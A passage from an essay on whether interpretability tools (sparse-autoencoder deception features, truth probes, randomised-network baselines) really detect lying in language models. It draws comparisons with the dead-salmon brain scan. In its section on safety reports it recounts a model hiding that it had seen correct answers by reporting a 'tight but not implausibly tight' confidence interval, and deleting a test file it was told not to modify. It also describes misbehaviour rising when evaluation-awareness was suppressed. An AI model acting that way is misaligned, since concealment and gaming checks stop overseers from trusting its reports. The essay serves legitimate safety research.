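| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features that best matched the probe changed the probe's score more but the answers less. The probe still has some use. When the researchers also accounted for how active each feature was, removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6 per cent of answers.

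But even features that clearly affected the answers did not represent honesty. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features control the model's output without making it more honest. The imbalance is partly due to the model having originally answered "True" 710 times. About 12 per cent of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4 per cent of its "False" ones.

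Testing different statements could have hidden this. If the researchers had tested only false statements that the model called true, every changed answer would have been a correction, and they might have concluded that they had removed the model's features for lying.

Steering with a direction can even have the opposite effect to the one its name implies. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, subtracting a direction derived from spontaneously deceptive replies raised the average score for fabrication from 6.2 to 20.4 at one strength, while six random directions gave scores between 4.1 and 10.5. A direction for the same kind of deception, taken from the end of the prompt instead of the reply, lowered the score to 3.6.

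To test a label, researchers need cases in which competing labels predict different results. A deception feature should be active when a model lies about something nobody has called secret, but not when it openly refuses to reveal a password or truthfully explains how a fraud works. Suppressing the feature should stop the lie without making the model reveal the password. The LessWrong post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compares 3,573 pairs of replies instead of relying on labels. In each pair, one reply hides the model's objective and the other admits it in response to the same prompt. But a confession has to mention the objective, so features that respond to that subject could also separate the pairs.

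### Deception features in safety reports

Anthropic uses SAE features in its safety reports on new models. In the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it said it had "experimented with" them as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The April report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger role. According to the summary *Section 4b*, an automated system sampled transcripts during training and flagged those in which features for deception and other worrying concepts reached the 99th percentile of activity. It then grouped these transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

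Investigators can sensibly use feature activity to choose which transcripts to read, even though it is an imperfect signal of deception. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain deception, and that 80 of these are among the 1,000 with the highest feature activity. Investigators could find most of the deception by reading those 1,000 transcripts, which are 1 per cent of the total. The other 920 they read would contain no deception, but they could judge each transcript by what the model did.

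In one case, Mythos Preview came across the correct answers to a task and tried to hide this by reporting a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic found that features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at the time. The concealment was already clear from the model's written reasoning, so the conclusion that it happened does not depend on the feature labels. Other labels could mislead more easily. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the report, lists a feature called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which could be active because a text is about guilt, even if no one feels guilty.

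The evidence is less certain when the written reasoning does not reveal the suspected thought. In another case, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. A separate tool, which translates activations into sentences, produced descriptions of worry about how a grader would react. The SAE showed an active feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for graders. Anthropic trusted the translations and suggested that its SAE might be too small to have learned such a feature. If so, a missing feature is weak evidence that the model is not thinking about something, just as a failed oxytocin experiment with an uncertain dose is weak evidence that oxytocin has no effect. Anthropic also notes that it did not test whether this apparent awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

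It does report a controlled causal test of vectors for a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. Suppressing these vectors in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misbehaviour. Control vectors, made from sentence pairs such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving, had smaller or non-significant effects. Similar controls would make the steering results for deception features much easier to interpret.

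Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) acknowledges that tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves" and introduces a method that turns activations into text. Full sentences can express much more than a two-word label, but a model writes them, so researchers need to check them, like labels, against the behaviour of the model being studied.

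## Explanations found in a dead salmon and in random networks

Researchers can check a method by applying it where there is nothing to find. If it still produces an explanation, its explanations elsewhere need more support. The best-known check of this kind is a brain imaging study of a dead salmon.

### Sixteen active voxels

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues described putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner recorded a signal that normally reflects brain activity, in thousands of small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, the researchers tested whether the signal was stronger during the photographs than during rest.

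Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at *p* < 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. That threshold sounds strict, but with no real activity at all it should still let through about

8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8 voxels.

Sixteen is not a surprising number either, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to come in clusters.

Researchers can correct for multiple comparisons by making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. The team used two less strict corrections, and neither left any active voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 per cent.

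The study showed that noise will produce findings if researchers run enough tests without correcting for the number of tests. It did not show that brain scanners cannot detect activity, or that most published findings were false. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 347 of 490 studies published in five journals in 2008 had used a correction. In Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett said he wanted to encourage the minority of researchers who did not use one to start. The study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and according to Scientific American's blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, it changed how researchers think about corrections.

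Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix other errors. If researchers pick the voxels that correlate best with a behaviour and then report the correlation in those same voxels, the reported correlation will be too high, because they have partly selected for noise that happened to match the behaviour. Even a real response in a living person would not reveal which emotion the person was judging, which is the problem of reverse inference.

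### Searching 8.4 million features

The altruism study by Zhang and colleagues drew on about 260,000 features in each of 32 layers, or 8.4 million in all. That is roughly a thousand times the number of voxels in the salmon scan. Suppose that a researcher tested every feature for a link with altruism at *p* < 0.05, and that no such link existed. The number of false positives would be about

8,400,000 × 0.05 = 420,000.

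Even the salmon study's threshold of 0.001 would let through 8,400 features. The simple correction would require each feature to have a *p*-value below about six in a billion.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the features and kept the top 2,048 rather than selecting them by *p*-value, so the 420,000 only illustrates the scale. Even if all 8.4 million scores were noise with a bell-shaped distribution, the ranking would still have a top 2,048. Each of those scores would lie at least 3.7 standard deviations from zero and would look impressive on its own.

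The team had two safeguards. First, a feature had to score highly, with the same sign, on all nine pairs of prompts. These are far from nine independent tests, because most of the pairs share at least one key word with the original, although one replaces both "generous" and "selfish" with "prosocial" and "egoistic". Second, the researchers intervened on the features they had selected. But their patching experiment used the original pair of prompts, which they had already used in selecting the features. This is similar to measuring a correlation in voxels chosen for having the highest correlations. The trust game is a cleaner test, because its prompt was not used to select the features.

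### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar demonstration with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave the model random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some directions passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

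A probe trained on the same activations also did better than chance, even on sentences it had not seen in training. Unlike the salmon result, this one need not be a fluke. Suppose the random weights happen to turn "awful" into the activations (2, −1) and "great" into (−1, 1). The numbers are arbitrary, but they are the same each time the word appears. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives "awful" a score of 3 and "great" a score of −2, so it can tell many bad reviews from good ones. The probe has correctly found information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had worked out the sentiment, because the network only passed on a scrambled copy of the words.

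### Four kinds of failure

The paper separates four problems that people often group together as unreliability. The first is estimation error, where the result depends on chance or a missing correction, as with the salmon's active voxels.

A second problem is poor fit, which occurs when even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the network badly. For example, suppose a model's honest answers have the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), and its lies have (0, 1) and (1, 0). The activations separate honest answers from lies perfectly, but a probe that uses a single direction and a cut-off can classify at most three of the four correctly, however much data it is trained on.

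Several explanations can also fit equally well. The paper describes a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the network still works and concludes that A produces the output. Another researcher switches off A and concludes that B produces it. Both explanations reproduce the output perfectly, and they are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one does not help.

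A different experiment can settle the matter in this case. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to be 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that uses only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A. Both nodes therefore matter, and either one is enough to make the output 1. The paper argues that real networks contain many such duplicate pathways, and that nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. It describes this as the deepest of the four problems because larger samples do not solve it.

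The last problem is that researchers can measure something other than what they claim to measure. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, found that few of the features that best matched a nearly perfect truth probe were among those that most influenced the model's answers. The probe's accuracy did not measure what drove those answers.

### A placebo for probes

The paper's proposed remedy for false discoveries is to compare a trained network with randomised ones. For a probe, the test has four steps:

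1. Train the probe on the trained network and record its accuracy on new examples.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones, keeping the same architecture.
3. Train a new probe on the randomised network, using the same texts and procedure, and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and count how often a randomised network does at least as well as the trained one.

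If *k* of *B* randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). If three of 100 do, it is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a *p*-value below 0.05 if none of them does at least as well as the trained one.

This comparison serves much the same purpose as the placebo group in the autism trial, where children given the placebo improved almost as much as those given oxytocin. Comparing a probe only with random guessing is like running that trial without a placebo group.

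*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports the test on three tasks, each with 100 randomised networks. When probes read the sentiment of film reviews from the trained BERT, every layer beat guessing by a large margin, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised networks, although the advantage tended to grow in later layers. When probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in the second task, only the middle layers remained significantly better than the randomised networks. The effects were also much smaller than when the baseline was always naming the most common part of speech.

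The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model called Pythia-160m. This time the researchers kept the model's learned word vectors, the numbers it assigns to each word before the first layer, and randomised the rest. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too consistent to be chance. The trained model had learned something about geography in its later layers, but much of the information the probe could extract was already in the word vectors.

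A probe's failure on this test does not show that the information is missing. The test measures how much more a probe can read when parts of the network are trained rather than randomised. Averaging the activations over a sentence may also favour the randomised networks, since a list of words is often enough to judge a film review.

The test would also be useful for lie detectors. A randomised network cannot lie, but researchers can run recorded conversations through it and train a probe on its activations. The most influential deception probe was trained on identical words that followed an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. Even random layers carry some information from earlier words to later ones, so a probe on a randomised network could probably distinguish the two instructions to some extent. The same comparison could help with the replies that all read "I do not know the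 answer", where the topic of the question may explain the probe's success. If a probe on a randomised network separated the lies from the honest denials just as well, the original probe's success would be no reason to think it had found anything about lying.

### Features without training

SAEs have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote and scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, a procedure much like the one researchers use to label features in a trained network.

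In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks mostly overlapped. As a further control, the team gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so the network had no consistent information about words, and scores fell to near chance. The randomised networks evidently did well because they preserve the identity of words, as in the BERT example.

Automatic descriptions of features can mislead. In its three strongest examples, one feature from a randomised network responded to the word "Christian", twice in the name of Hans Christian Andersen and once in a remark about Christian leaders. Its automatic description mentioned proper nouns and words with "strong semantic connotations often related to religion or technology". In the same way, a feature that responds only to the word "lie" could easily be labelled "deception", even in a network that has never learned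 anything.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mostly those that occurred most often, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well with the wrong features.

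They then tested SAEs on real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This version scored almost as well as a fully trained SAE.

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
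| Predicting a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near random" overstates how random these features are, though. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given meaningful one. If *r* is the random start and *t* is a meaningful direction perpendicular to it, the direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*t* has a similarity of 0.8 with *r*, as the rule requires, but also 0.6 with *t*. Training could therefore move these features a good deal toward meaningful directions.

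SAEs with completely fixed random directions are a stricter comparison, and they did worse than fully trained SAEs on two of the tests. One type reproduced 58 per cent of the variation instead of 85, and another scored about 0.6 instead of 0.73 at editing facts. But at one setting they matched the fully trained SAE at predicting a concept from a single feature, with a score of 0.70. Among more than 70,000 features, one will often track a concept reasonably well whatever its direction. These SAEs could still learn when each feature should be active, so they were not entirely random.

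The results show that a high-scoring description is weak evidence that a feature plays a part in the model's own computation. A "deception" feature needs to outperform features from a randomised network or a randomised SAE on the same task. The results do not show that SAE features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not SAEs in general.

### What the random networks leave standing

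Defenders of these methods can point out that trained networks differ measurably from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, while in randomised networks most features stayed tied to one or a few words. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still fitted a single description. Heap and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers using SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. The results from random networks are therefore mainly evidence against the average description score, and a better measure could still separate learned features from inherited ones. For example, a deception feature that responded to lies in many different wordings would pass a test that the "Christian"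 feature fails.

Another reply is that good studies already test their findings on new data, which does protect against the salmon's error. Bennett and colleagues accept that researchers can use a looser threshold to choose a brain region if they then test it on separate data. Tiwari and colleagues did something similar by ranking features on half of their statements and removing them on the other half. Removing features that mattered for both the probe and the model still changed the most answers, 12.2 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for features that matched only the probe and 1.0 per cent for random ones. But the gap between the first two groups was narrower than in the main experiment, where removing the first kind changed 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many features the researchers removed, and removing the second kind changed 6 per cent.

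However, testing on new data of the same kind cannot catch every error. The probe on the random BERT also passed a test on sentences it had not seen, because good and bad reviews use different words in any sample. To catch that error, researchers need either a randomised network or new data in which the answer cannot be inferred from the words alone, such as lies and honest replies with the same wording.

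The most practical reply is that an explanation can be useful even if it isn't unique or doesn't reflect what the network computes. If a probe reliably catches lies in new situations, a developer may not care whether it detects the model's intentions or some side effect of lying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees, but points out that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline and a measure of uncertainty. For a lie detector, an obvious baseline is a program that uses only the text.

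Uniqueness matters more when developers want to change a model than when they want to monitor it. In the network with nodes A and B, a monitor could read either node and always be right about the output. But if a developer knew only about A and switched it off to stop the network from outputting 1, the network would still output 1.
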